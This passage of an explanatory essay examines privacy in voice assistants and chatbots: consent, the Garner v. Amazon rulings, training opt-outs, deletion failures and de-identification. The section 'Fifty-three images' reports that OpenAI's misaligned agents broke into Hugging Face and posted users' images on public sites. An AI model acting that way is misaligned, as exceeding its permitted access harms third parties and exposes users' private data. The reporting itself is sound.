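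Others begin to question how their work is used only after they have done it. Katie labelled images on Mechanical Turk and stopped when a task had her tag photos of border crossings, which made her wonder what her earlier work had been used for. Like many workers there, she was paid by the task, and she said that workers skip long consent documents because "time is money".

Ajmani and colleagues describe participation as a ladder with three rungs: being informed, consenting, and having agency, meaning the capacity to shape the outcome. Each rung depends on the ones below it, and Sabrina's case shows that someone can be stuck on the first. Falen, a happier participant, labels mental health conversations for a company whose product she supports, and she can turn down a session that is too upsetting. Her employer can offer her another session, but a moderator whose words are already in a dataset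 has no such arrangement with the companies that use it.

These twelve people were chosen for their involvement with AI, so their views can't show how many data suppliers feel as Sabrina does. They were also not discussing voice assistants. Kayla, an activist who supports teaching the public about AI, worried that such teaching could shift responsibility onto individuals. She said people don't need to understand their kitchen appliances because they expect companies and regulators to make them safe.

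### Garner v. Amazon

The lawsuit over Alexa's false wakes, Garner v. Amazon, tests how far the law expects customers to inform themselves. People who had registered a device claimed that Amazon had violated Washington State's Consumer Protection Act by deceiving them about how it collected, used and kept recordings. People who lived with a device that someone else had registered claimed that Amazon had broken state and federal wiretap laws, which restrict secretly recording conversations.

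In July 2025, Judge Lasnik allowed the registered users to sue for damages as a class, with a few plaintiffs representing everyone in the same position. He did not allow the others to do so because, according to MLex's *Alexa users get one class certified in US privacy suit against Amazon* (2025), they had offered no way to work out how many unauthorised recordings Amazon had made of each person, and so no way to calculate the damages.

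On March 31, 2026, he dismissed the registered users' claim. To win, they had to show, among other things, that Amazon had done something unfair or deceptive that injured their business or property. For deception, it was enough that Amazon's conduct could mislead a substantial part of the public, even if Amazon didn't intend to deceive anyone.

The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington found that Amazon had disclosed most of what the plaintiffs complained about. Customers learned during registration that the device could wake by mistake. Since 2014, Amazon's FAQs had explained that the device sent a little audio from before the wake word. The first registration screen told customers that Amazon kept Alexa audio to provide and improve its services, and they had to accept the terms to continue. The court saw nothing in that wording that limited Amazon to improving Alexa.

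The plaintiffs argued that the FAQs shouldn't count, because nobody had to agree to them. Lasnik replied that the question was whether Amazon's disclosures, taken together, could deceive the public, not "affirmative consent or the existence of a legally binding contract." He accepted that a company could bury an important fact in documents so long or hard to find that most customers would miss it. But in his view, Amazon's FAQs were easy to find and clearly written, and the plaintiffs could not ignore them to prove that Amazon had left something out.

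Lasnik assumed for the sake of argument that Amazon had misled people about its handling of false-wake recordings before 2019 and about its failure to delete data as promised. The claim still failed. Amazon had undisputed evidence that no human had reviewed false wakes from the plaintiffs' accounts, and none of the plaintiffs said they had tried to delete a recording. The plaintiffs also argued that Amazon had taken valuable voice data without paying. Lasnik was willing to assume that this was an injury, but they had to show that it would not have happened without the deception. They offered no evidence that they had read the disclosures, so he ruled that the disclosures could not have caused their loss.

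Both halves of this reasoning have some merit. A company can't make customers read, and it would be odd to award people damages for a misleading sentence that never influenced them. But Lasnik asked only whether Amazon had deceived people. He explicitly set aside whether they had consented, so he did not find that they knew what they were agreeing to.

The user studies suggest that many people didn't know what they were agreeing to. Since at least January 2017, Amazon's registration screen had told customers that the company kept their audio. Two years later, fewer than half of the speaker owners surveyed by Malkin and colleagues knew that the companies kept recordings indefinitely. The comparison is rough because about a third of those owners had Google speakers, and because a notice that a company keeps audio may not specify for how long. Still, a notice can be clear enough to defeat a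 claim of deception even if it doesn't inform most of the people who click past it.

The causation rule fits false statements better than omissions. When a company leaves something important out of a privacy notice, even a customer who never reads the notices can be harmed, because other people might have read the disclosure and objected, as they did when human review became public in 2019. Under Lasnik's test, that customer would struggle to show that the omission had harmed them.

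In April 2026, the plaintiffs asked him to reinstate the class claims. They argued that he had ignored competing evidence about whether Amazon had clearly disclosed accidental recordings, according to Law360's *Garner et al v. Amazon.com Inc et al*. Amazon opposed the request in May.

### People who never clicked "accept"

Bystanders did better in the March order, partly because they had not agreed to anything. Amazon's terms are written to bind everyone who uses Alexa under the customer's account. Lasnik rejected this for the wiretap claims, reasoning that using an appliance someone else bought doesn't mean a person knows about the contract that covers it.

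One spouse, Michael McNealy, was still bound by the terms. He had bought the first device with his wife, let her use his name and asked her to set up features for him, so Lasnik treated her as his agent and dismissed his claim. Lorlie Tesoriero's husband had bought and set up their device, but Amazon could not show that she had authorised him to accept the terms for her.

Amazon also argued that Tesoriero had consented by using Alexa. Lasnik agreed about her commands, because the device can't carry out a spoken request without recording it. He disagreed about false wakes, because she wasn't using any technology when she was talking to her husband, and policies published somewhere on the internet did not prove that she knew about accidental recordings.

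Lasnik ruled differently on recordings made after she sued. By 2021 she plainly knew about false wakes, and she kept living with the device and using it, so he held that she had consented by implication to any later accidental recordings. Only her claim over the earlier recordings survived under Washington law.

The judge relied on a Washington Supreme Court decision that someone who communicates while knowing that the message will be recorded consents to the recording. That is reasonable for someone leaving a message on an answering machine, because they can hang up. But Tesoriero's alternatives were to persuade her husband to get rid of the device or to avoid private conversations near it in her own home. The EDPB would not call a choice free if refusing were that burdensome. The ruling also gives bystanders an awkward incentive not to learn about false wakes, because one who reads about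 them and stays in the house may lose a claim that an uninformed bystander would keep.

Tesoriero's remaining claims, along with those of Ricky Babani in Florida and Caron Watkins in Maryland, could go ahead. Someone will have to decide whether Amazon's accidental recordings count as intentional under federal law, given that it sold the devices knowing that false wakes would happen. Amazon also argued that the clips were too short or garbled to be private conversations. Lasnik thought this might be true of some of them, but said that finding out would require analyzing each recording.

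## What do the privacy settings and opt-outs change?

Lorlie Tesoriero could not have used a setting to stop Alexa from recording her, because her husband held the account. Companies cite the settings that account holders have as proof that customers are in control. How much control those settings give depends on whether they are on or off by default, and on what continues after someone turns them off.

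### Turning off training in ChatGPT

Suppose a woman who pays for ChatGPT Plus decides in December 2026 that she doesn't want OpenAI to train on her chats. She opens Data controls in the settings and turns off "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts, according to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*. The change covers her account on the web and on her phone.

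After a user opts out, OpenAI promises not to train on their new conversations, but its *How your data is used to improve model performance* makes no such promise about earlier ones. If OpenAI has already trained on those, opting out can't undo it.

The switch also doesn't cover some kinds of new data. If a user rates a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the whole conversation can still be used for training, and Mireshghallah and Li found that the same applies when she picks the better of two replies from ChatGPT. OpenAI reasons that she has chosen to give feedback. But someone who clicks thumbs-down on a bad answer about a rash probably thinks she is rating that one answer, not sharing everything she typed about her health in the previous hour.

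Voice mode and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, have separate training switches. The Codex switch covers the extra material the tool draws from a programmer's working environment, and neither the ChatGPT switch nor an opt-out through OpenAI's privacy portal changes it. If someone uses ChatGPT without signing in, their choice applies only to that browser, so they have to make it again on every device. The list of separate controls also changes. In March 2026, OpenAI's explanation to users included a switch for Sora, its video tool, but by August it listed Codex instead.

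OpenAI sometimes trains on conversations for safety reasons even when users have opted out. During sessions in Daybreak, one of its Trusted Access programmes for more sensitive work, OpenAI may use what people type to improve its models regardless of their settings. It says this strengthens its safeguards against cyber misuse. OpenAI discloses the exception, which is narrow enough that most ChatGPT users will never come across it.

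The opt-out does limit who reads her chats. OpenAI says its staff or contractors may look at a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or fix a problem, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models. Opting out removes only the last reason, but that is the reason for the contractor programme Cox described in September 2026. The opt-out is therefore worth using for someone mainly worried about strangers rating her conversations.

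Opting out of training doesn't change how long OpenAI stores a ChatGPT user's old chats, and archiving a chat doesn't change whether OpenAI may train on it. Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of the user's history and out of training, but OpenAI may still keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes. If the user saves a temporary chat, it becomes an ordinary one and follows their usual settings.

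### Anthropic changes the default

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on an ordinary Claude user's chats only if the person had explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on August 28, announced that the company would start asking all Free, Pro and Max users whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users would see a pop-up, and after October 8 they had to choose in order to keep using Claude.

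Anthropic presented this as giving users a choice. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, called it a move from opt-in to opt-out. She works for Open Terms Archive, which records changes to companies' terms. Both descriptions are partly right. Anthropic required every user to answer, which OpenAI does not, and people could refuse and keep using Claude. But the pop-up's training switch was on by default, so anyone who clicked "Accept" without turning it off agreed to training.

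Under European law, a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. Wheeler noted that Anthropic's policy relied on a "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society, rather than on consent. A company can rely on that ground only if its interest outweighs the harm to the person, who also has a right to object.

A user's choice about training also determines how long Anthropic keeps their data. The existing 30-day retention period continues for people who refuse and becomes five years for people who agree. The change applies to new chats and to old ones that a user resumes. Since Anthropic may train on the entire related conversation, someone who reopens a chat from 2024 to ask one more question may be contributing all of it.

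As with ChatGPT, turning off training doesn't exclude every conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user rates a reply, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Anthropic first separates the feedback from the user's ID and doesn't combine it with their other chats. It can also use conversations that its systems flag for safety review, including to train models for its Safeguards team, which enforces its usage rules.

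There is a good argument for the safety exception: if people could opt out of it, those trying to misuse Claude would be among the first to do so, and Anthropic would have fewer examples from which to learn to recognise them. But users can't see the criteria, and someone writing a crime novel or asking about the medicines in a relative's cabinet might be flagged just like someone planning harm. Mireshghallah and Li reported that in 2025 Anthropic kept flagged conversations for up to two years and the related safety scores for up to seven, far longer than the 30 days that someone who had opted out of training might expect.

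People who agree can change their minds later. According to the guide *Does Anthropic train on your data*, Anthropic says it won't use old or new chats in future training once the setting is off. This goes further than OpenAI's promise about new conversations, but it doesn't cover data in a training run that has already started.

Anthropic has since made other changes to its policy. The latest one listed in its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026, and covered topics such as connected apps and checks on users' age or identity. It did not change the training choice.

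### Six companies and two classes of customer

Anthropic's change removed the main exception to an industry pattern. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) examined how six American companies handle conversations with their chatbots: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. By some estimates, these companies hold nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market.

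The Stanford University researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to other relevant documents. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected whatever the company showed new users. This gave them 28 documents, which they classified by hand using categories drawn mainly from California's consumer privacy law. One researcher classified each document and another checked the result.

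The researchers concluded that all six companies appear to train on users' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose privacy policies did not mention training on chats. The researchers relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot that Amazon might retain and review users' interactions to improve its services, "including AI models". Their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified". They found no clear way to opt out in Google's or Meta's policies, though the table lists an opt-out for Google.

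The six companies differ in what other data they train on. Microsoft said it excluded the contents of uploaded files and did not train on the chats of signed-in users under 18. Google trained on the data of teenagers aged 13 to 18 only if they opted in. Meta said it also used posts, photos and captions from its other products, but not private messages. A person who turns off training in a chatbot may therefore still supply training data through the same company's other services. King and colleagues found it hard to tell whether using a product such as Google Docs produces training data for Gemini.

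The study describes what companies tell the public, which may not match what they do. A company that says it "may" train on uploaded images might never have done so, and another might use data it doesn't mention. The policies also keep changing, and several changed during the study. Still, OpenAI's and Anthropic's pages in 2026 match the study's description of those two companies.

Business customers' data is better protected by default. OpenAI does not train on content from ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare accounts, or on data sent by software developers who build on its models, unless the organisation opts in. Anthropic's 2025 change likewise left out its business, government and education services. So if a lawyer pastes a contract into her firm's ChatGPT account, OpenAI will not train on it by default, but if she pastes it into her personal account, OpenAI may train on it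 unless she has opted out.

King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system in which paying customers have privacy by default. Bargaining power explains the difference better than payment does, since ChatGPT Plus and Pro subscribers also pay, yet their data sharing is on by default, as it is for people with free accounts. A bank has lawyers who read the contract and can take thousands of users elsewhere if it dislikes the terms, while a single subscriber can only accept them or leave. The companies' treatment of businesses also shows that they can run a chatbot under an opt-in rule when customers insist on one.

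### Alexa loses a setting

A company can also withdraw a setting that people already use. Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the device convert their requests into text itself and send Amazon only the text. Amazon offered the option in the United States, in English, on the fourth-generation Echo Dot, the Echo Show 10 and the Echo Show 15.

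That month, Amazon emailed users of the option to say it was ending, explaining that Alexa's new generative AI features relied on the processing power of its cloud. After March 28, every Echo sent the audio of each request to Amazon. Amazon moved these customers to a different setting, "Don't save recordings", under which it deletes the audio after handling the request.

Amazon's explanation is reasonable for the new features, since a small speaker can't run a large language model. It is less convincing for people who only wanted timers and weather forecasts, which had worked under the old setting. These customers also have to trust Amazon more, because their recordings used to stay on the speaker and now they have to believe that Amazon deletes every one. The FTC's case over children's voices concerned recordings that Amazon had failed to delete.

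Choosing not to save recordings also disables Voice ID, which lets Alexa tell members of a household apart and give each person their own calendar and reminders. Voice ID needs some sample of each person's voice, but it's less obvious that it needs Amazon to keep the recording of every request. Amazon could come closer to meeting the condition of free choice by keeping a short voice sample, with permission, for people who want Voice ID but don't want Amazon to save anything else.

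### Meta rewrites its terms

In October 2026, Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, prepared to collect data from its business customers without offering them a setting to control it. Its new commercial terms would have let Meta, or anyone acting for it, run automated tools over websites linked to a customer's products or services. Meta could then "use any content from such domains, web pages, or URLs" to develop, improve and train its products (Cole, 2026, *Everyone Everywhere Hated Meta’s New AI Training Terms. Now, They’re On Pause*).

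The terms applied to any business use of Meta's services, not only advertising, according to Kubicki's *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026). This included running a Facebook Page or a WhatsApp channel. A potter with an Instagram account for her shop would have agreed to let Meta copy her website, including any photographs of her customers. A newspaper with a Facebook Page would have agreed on behalf of its journalists and everyone they had quoted. Critics objected that the terms bound every business customer, whether or not it agreed, and offered no payment, according to the Free Speech Center's *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026).

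Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, first reported the change on October 15. Its later article, *Meta pulls down controversial terms of service* (Tameez, 2026), describes what followed. On October 16, Meta removed the word "train" and limited its use of the content to "advertising and business products". This did not reassure critics, because a company can develop an AI product for advertisers without calling the work training. On October 23, Meta postponed the start date from October 30 to November 20, and on October 28 it promised to consult publishers first.

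By then, media organisations in Norway and Brazil had won preliminary injunctions against the terms. In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation on October 30 into whether Meta was abusing a dominant position. The CMA (2026) was concerned that businesses would have no choice about whether or how Meta used their content. It has not decided whether Meta broke the law. On November 5, Meta took down the preview of the new terms and said that they would not take effect on November 20, but it has not abandoned them.

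The pause also left Meta's older terms in force. Kubicki found that the main commercial terms, from March 2024, contain no clause about crawling websites. But Meta's separate terms for advertisers already let it crawl their sites, and Southern (2026) reported in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that this includes crawling for training. The protests therefore protected the potter who only posts pictures of her bowls, but not one who has paid to advertise them.

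Meta began training AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, and people in the EU and the UK can object to its use of their information in AI. Some European users found the objection form before the new terms were due to take effect. In *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, 2026), users described opening Instagram's privacy centre, choosing to object and writing down their reasons. Meta then emailed them to say that it had approved the objection.

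Cole, whose accounts are based in the United States, couldn't see the option from there. When she made her connection appear to come from London, she could see it, but the form then displayed a message that it was "only available to people in certain regions". She got the same result from Belgium. Meta evidently has a working way for people to object but offers it only in some places.

The form may not have stopped the copying of business websites, even for Europeans. Data protection law covers information about identifiable people, and a company's product descriptions usually don't qualify. The potter could object to Meta's use of a photograph of herself, but she would have a weaker case against its use of the text about her glazes.

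### The case for default collection

Companies that collect data unless people object say the data improves their AI systems. OpenAI says that training on conversations makes its models more accurate, more capable and safer. Anthropic says it makes its models better at coding and reasoning, and makes its systems for detecting harmful content less likely to flag harmless conversations. That would help a crime novelist, for example. Microsoft, quoted by King and colleagues, argues that its models will understand regional languages and cultural references better if they learn from more kinds of conversation.

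Microsoft's argument is the most interesting one, because it suggests that an opt-in system might be unfair as well as inconvenient. People who volunteer their data may differ from those who don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot has ten million users and 1 percent of them write in Welsh. If the company uses everyone's chats, it has data from 100,000 Welsh writers. If 5 percent of users opt in, and Welsh writers are half as willing as the rest, it has:

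100,000 × 0.025 = 2,500 Welsh writers

The chatbot may then serve them worse than it otherwise would, even though each of them was free to refuse.

If too few Welsh speakers opted in, the company could ask them specifically, explain why it needs their chats and pay them. Opt-out data isn't a fair sample of users either, because it leaves out business accounts and people who used the switch to opt out. An opt-in rule also wouldn't necessarily leave a company this large seriously short of data. ChatGPT had 700 million users in August 2025, so if only 1 percent opted in, OpenAI would have chats from seven million people. Before September 2025, Anthropic was building some of the leading models without training on ordinary users' chats by default. It presumably expected to gain something by changing its policy, but the opt-in rule had not kept it from competing.

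The companies' case also depends on why people leave the switch on. An opt-out saves users a needless question if most are happy to contribute, but the company is benefiting from their inattention if most have never noticed the switch. King and colleagues cite research on defaults to argue that most people don't change them, especially when they can't tell what a setting does. However, they reviewed policies and did not measure how many people opt out.

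An experiment on organ donation helps to separate the two explanations. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked 161 people online whether they would be donors. They told some people that they would be donors only if they opted in, and others that they would be donors unless they opted out. A third group had to choose with no default.

| How the researchers asked | Agreed to donate |
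|---|---|
| Opt-in | 42% |
| Opt-out | 82% |
| No default | 79% |

Making people organ donors by default nearly doubled the number of donors, even though changing the default took almost no effort. The group without a default gives the best idea of what people wanted when they had to think about it, and the opt-out came close to that. This gives the companies' argument some support, since an opt-out can match what people want. But it could go against their wishes for chatbot conversations, where people give up something private and the company profits.

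The surveys of chatbot users don't show why most people don't opt out. The 7 percent opt-out rate that Tao and colleagues cite could mean that the other 93 percent were content, or that many of them misunderstood the choice. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages don't include opt-out rates.

The wording of these settings matters too. King and colleagues criticise the label "Improve the model for everyone" because it makes refusing seem selfish. Training on people's chats can improve the model, but the label mentions only that benefit, and a person who reads it quickly might not realise that it concerns their own conversations. "Let OpenAI train on my chats" would be clearer.

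King and colleagues want lawmakers to require opt-in for training and to forbid companies from enrolling children by default. A compulsory question with no preset answer would be a compromise, and it would avoid some of the bias that worries Microsoft because everyone would have to answer. Anthropic has already shown that a compulsory question is practical by requiring every existing user to make a selection before continuing. If its switch had started in neither position, the company would have learned how many users actually wanted to help train Claude.

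## Does deleting a recording or chat remove it?

Opting out of training mostly affects what a company does with someone's words in future. A person who regrets something they have already said or typed needs the company to delete it. Amazon and OpenAI both let users delete recordings or chats, but there are usually several copies, and the delete button may not remove them all. Even when it does, deletion doesn't change a model that has already trained on the words.

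### One request, many copies

If someone asks an Echo when the nearest pharmacy opens, Alexa stores the request as an audio file and a transcript. A large online service will typically also write a log entry to help engineers trace faults, keep duplicate databases in case a machine fails, and make regular backups. If a reviewer labels the clip, another copy goes into a labelled dataset. Researchers may copy that dataset to test each new version of the speech recogniser on the same examples. Removing clips would make the scores harder to compare, so researchers have a reason to keep them all.

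The delete button sends an instruction only to the systems that engineers have connected to it. If a company has lost track of where its data goes, some copies will remain.

Backups make immediate deletion difficult even for a careful company. Suppose a company makes a backup every night and keeps each one for 35 days. If the man deletes his recording on March 1, it stays in the February 28 backup until April 4. Editing dozens of old backups for every request would be slow and could damage them, so the company may let them expire instead. If engineers have to restore the February 28 backup before then, the recording comes back unless the company has kept a list of deletions to apply again. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's 30 days for deleted chats, leaves room for this kind of delay.

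Copies that leave the company are even harder to get back. No setting in a Google account could have retrieved the roughly one thousand clips that reached VRT NWS. Two ChatGPT users have also brought a proposed class action alleging that outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. If those companies store what they review, fully deleting a chat would require deleting it from their systems too.

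### The case against Amazon

On May 31, 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice sued Amazon on behalf of the FTC over copies of data that customers thought they had deleted. Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations in the department's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), so no court decided whether they were true.

Amazon told customers that they could erase single recordings, clear their whole history or have old recordings removed automatically. According to the government, until mid-2019 these options removed the audio but left the transcripts in other data stores, where Amazon could still use them to improve its products. The play button and the written text both disappeared from the customer's screen, so the customer had good reason to think both files were gone. The transcript of a question about a pharmacy would reveal as much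 as the audio.

The government also objected to how many Amazon employees could hear the recordings that remained. Of the 30,000 employees with access between August 2018 and September 2019, about 15,000 had no business need for it. Many didn't work on Alexa products, and giving them access broke Amazon's own rules.

The children's part of the case rested on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a US law that covers children under 13. Its rules let parents have their child's data deleted, and companies may keep the data only as long as reasonably necessary for the purpose they collected it for. Alexa had more than 800,000 child profiles, each with a name, birth date and gender. By default, Amazon kept the children's recordings and transcripts forever, even if a child had stopped using the profile years earlier. It did not add an option to delete recordings automatically after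 three or 18 months until September 2019, two months after the FTC first demanded information from it.

Amazon said it kept children's recordings to answer their requests, let parents review them, and improve speech recognition. The government replied that Alexa needs a recording for only a few seconds to answer a request, and that parents can check on their children without a permanent archive. It also said that improving Alexa didn't require indefinite storage, but this reply was weaker because it didn't explain why. Old recordings of children probably do have some value for training, but COPPA still limits how long a company can keep them.

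Amazon's longest-running failure involved location data from the Alexa phone app. Some of this data was kept in secondary storage that deletion requests didn't reach, and employees regularly used it to improve Alexa. Amazon found the problem in February 2018 and marked it as fixed that October. In April 2019 it discovered that the fix hadn't worked, and took corrective action in September. It found more deletion errors that month, twice in 2020, in February 2021 and in early 2022. Even with access to all its own systems, Amazon took four years to find the errors, and customers had no way to check.

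### What the settlement required

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), Amazon agreed to pay a $25 million penalty. The money went to the US Treasury, so parents received none of it. The government put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, which gives a sense of the size of the penalty:

$25 million ÷ $380 billion × 525,600 minutes in a year ≈ 35 minutes of revenue

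The restrictions on Amazon's conduct matter more than the $25 million penalty. Amazon must delete voice and location data when a customer asks, and must not mislead customers about how long it keeps recordings or who can hear them. If a child's profile goes unused for 18 months, Amazon must delete its data unless a parent asks to keep it. The court approved the order that July, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*.

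Under the order, once Amazon has processed a deletion, it also can't use the deleted data to create or improve any "data product", a term that includes models. This rules out training on a copy that the deletion missed. But Amazon may keep using any product it built before the deletion, including a speech recogniser trained on the deleted recordings. Withdrawing consent under the GDPR has the same limit.

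Under the order, Amazon must disclose why it keeps recordings and how customers can delete them, but it can still keep an active adult customer's recordings until that customer acts to delete them. The 20-year privacy programme that Amazon must run covers only location data.

Customers still can't check that a deletion has worked. An Amazon vice president must certify every year for ten years that the company is complying, and Amazon must keep records of deletion requests and how it handled them. The FTC can ask for documents and interview employees who agree to it. This is much better than relying on a privacy policy, because a false statement to a regulator carries legal risk. However, the order doesn't require an outside auditor to search Amazon's systems for surviving copies. Amazon's engineers once wrongly believed they had fixed the location problem, so even an honest certificate could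 be wrong.

The FTC advised other businesses to also look for copies in backups and separate databases. A company can do that only if it keeps an up-to-date record of where its data goes, including the copies its researchers make.

### When a court forbids deletion

A court may also order a company to keep deleted data. In December 2023, *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that they had used its articles without permission to build their AI systems. The newspaper wanted ChatGPT's replies as evidence of how often the chatbot reproduced its articles or helped people get around its paywall. OpenAI was deleting some of those replies, partly because users asked it to.

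On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it. The New York Times and the other plaintiffs suing OpenAI argued that people who had used ChatGPT to read paywalled articles might be especially likely to delete their chats, so the surviving chats could be misleading.

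OpenAI explained the order to its users on June 5, more than three weeks after it took effect. Until then, many people will have clicked "delete" believing the chat would be gone within 30 days. The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, along with most data from software developers who used OpenAI's models. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or developers whose contracts provided for no data retention. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small legal and security team could access it.

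OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Aidan Hunt, a ChatGPT user who said he had learned of the order from an online forum, asked to join the case to defend users' privacy. Wang refused and rejected his argument that the order amounted to mass surveillance. Hunt's concern about representation was reasonable, because the chats belonged to people who had no part in the dispute. OpenAI argued for their privacy, but it also had its own reasons to want the evidence kept from the newspaper.

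In October 2025, Wang approved the parties' agreement to end OpenAI's general duty to preserve newly deleted data as of September 26. OpenAI returned to its usual 30-day deletion schedule, but the logs it had already saved remained available for the lawsuit, and it had to keep preserving data from certain accounts the plaintiffs had identified. A chat deleted in July 2025 could therefore still be stored, while one deleted that November would usually be erased within 30 days.

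Courts have good reason to stop companies from destroying evidence, even when a user asks for a chat to be deleted. But the order covered an enormous number of conversations unrelated to journalism. The two sides later argued over a sample of 20 million chats, which suggests that a sample might have been enough from the start. In November 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over that sample with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld the decision in January 2026. Users whose chats were in the sample had no chance to refuse. The judges relied on the removal of identifying details and on limits on who could see the chats to protect these users.

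### Fifty-three images

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had posted images from ChatGPT users on public image-hosting sites. Agents are models that carry out tasks on their own, using tools such as a web browser. OpenAI had been searching its logs since July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes that break-in to models that resorted to unacceptable methods to solve hard tasks.

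The agents apparently got the images from OpenAI's own training data, according to *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026). OpenAI used the data in a research environment where agents could also reach outside websites, and some agents sent parts of the data to those sites. Most of what they sent had not come from users. OpenAI counted 53 instances involving users' images "to date", according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), and it was still working backwards through its logs month by month. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) noted that it was unclear whether this meant 53 images or 53 users, some of whom might have uploaded several.

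The links were unlisted, so people were unlikely to find them by searching, but anyone with a link could open the image. By late September, the hosting sites had removed most but not all of the images at OpenAI's request. OpenAI called the posting "not an appropriate use of this data". It declined to tell Reuters when the agents had posted the images or whether any showed real people, so outsiders can't judge how serious the leak was.

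Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that the images came from people who had not opted out of training. *The Brussels Times* described them as users who "had agreed", but "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default, so some of them may never have considered whether to agree. Opting out in time would have kept an image out of this collection. The setting is therefore useful even to someone who doesn't mind helping to train a model, because it limits how many copies of their data exist and where a company uses them.

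Deleting a chat may not remove every copy of it. OpenAI's policy allows it to keep chats that it has already de-identified and detached from an account. If a woman uploads a photograph of a rash and deletes the conversation a month later, OpenAI may already have copied the photograph into its training data. That copy could remain, and an AI agent could post it after she thought it was gone.

### The cost of removing names

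OpenAI (2025) says that before training on a conversation, it separates the conversation from the user's account, then filters out identifying information. Its tool for this, Privacy Filter, is a language model that detects and masks details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that OpenAI also ran a version of this tool on the leaked images. The company said it could not link the images to anyone's account.

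This protects users, because a contractor who rates a chat or a stranger who finds a leaked image doesn't also receive the user's name and email address. But OpenAI also couldn't identify the owners of the 53 images or notify them directly, according to Begeek's *Des images d’utilisateurs d’OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026). Those users can't find out whether they were affected or ask OpenAI to find and delete the remaining copies.

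De-identification also reduced the reach of the Amazon settlement. The order's definition of voice information excludes any recording that Amazon can't reasonably link to other personal details. If Amazon detaches an adult's clip from the account and puts it in a research set, the order no longer gives the customer a right to have that copy deleted. The order treats children differently, because its definition of personal information includes audio that contains a child's voice. But a parent's request won't help much if Amazon can't tell which clips are the child's.

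A record can identify someone through its link to an account or through its content, and de-identification removes the account link more reliably than the identifying content. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that some personal details might survive de-identification, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. A photograph may show a face, a tattoo or the view from a bedroom window. A colleague who saw the picture of the woman with the rash could therefore recognise her, even if OpenAI had no way of knowing that it was hers.

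A company can choose how completely to cut the link between a chat and the customer's account. It could replace the account name with a random code and keep the list matching codes to accounts in a separate system that few employees can open. When a customer deletes a chat, software would look up the code, erase the copies of the chat that carry it, and then erase the list entry. After a leak, the company could use the same list to find out whom to notify.

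| How the company stores a training copy | Can it find the copy when the user asks? | What a leak of the copy reveals |
|---|---|---|
| With the account name | Yes | The content and whose it is |
| With a code and a separate list | Yes, while the list exists | The content, and whose it is if the list leaks too |
| With no link | Generally no | The content, including any details the filter missed |

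The separate list is itself a risk, because a hacker could steal it or a court could order the company to hand it over. The company could limit this risk by destroying the list after training on the data, or after a fixed period announced in advance. Users would then know how long they could fully delete their data, and after that the unlinked copy would be more anonymous. For sensitive images, a company could decide that neither arrangement is good enough and keep no training copy.

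A company that has cut the link between images and the people who uploaded them can still offer those people some help after a leak. OpenAI could notify everyone whose images were eligible for training, although nearly all of them would be unaffected and some would worry needlessly. It could also let people submit an image they remember uploading, which software would compare with the leaked ones. That would work only for people who still had the picture, and they would have to trust OpenAI with it again.

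Neither a list of codes nor a notice to account holders would reach other people who appear in the pictures. If one of the 53 images shows a user's friend at a party, even a company with perfect records could notify only the user, who would have to tell the friend.

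## Can a trained model be made to forget someone's data?

If OpenAI deleted every stored copy of that party photograph, the models it had already trained on the picture would not change. Mireshghallah and Li report that xAI likewise can't remove data from its Grok models after training on it. For about ten years, researchers have tried to solve this problem with machine unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. How much people need unlearning depends on what a model retains of one person's words.

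### What models memorise

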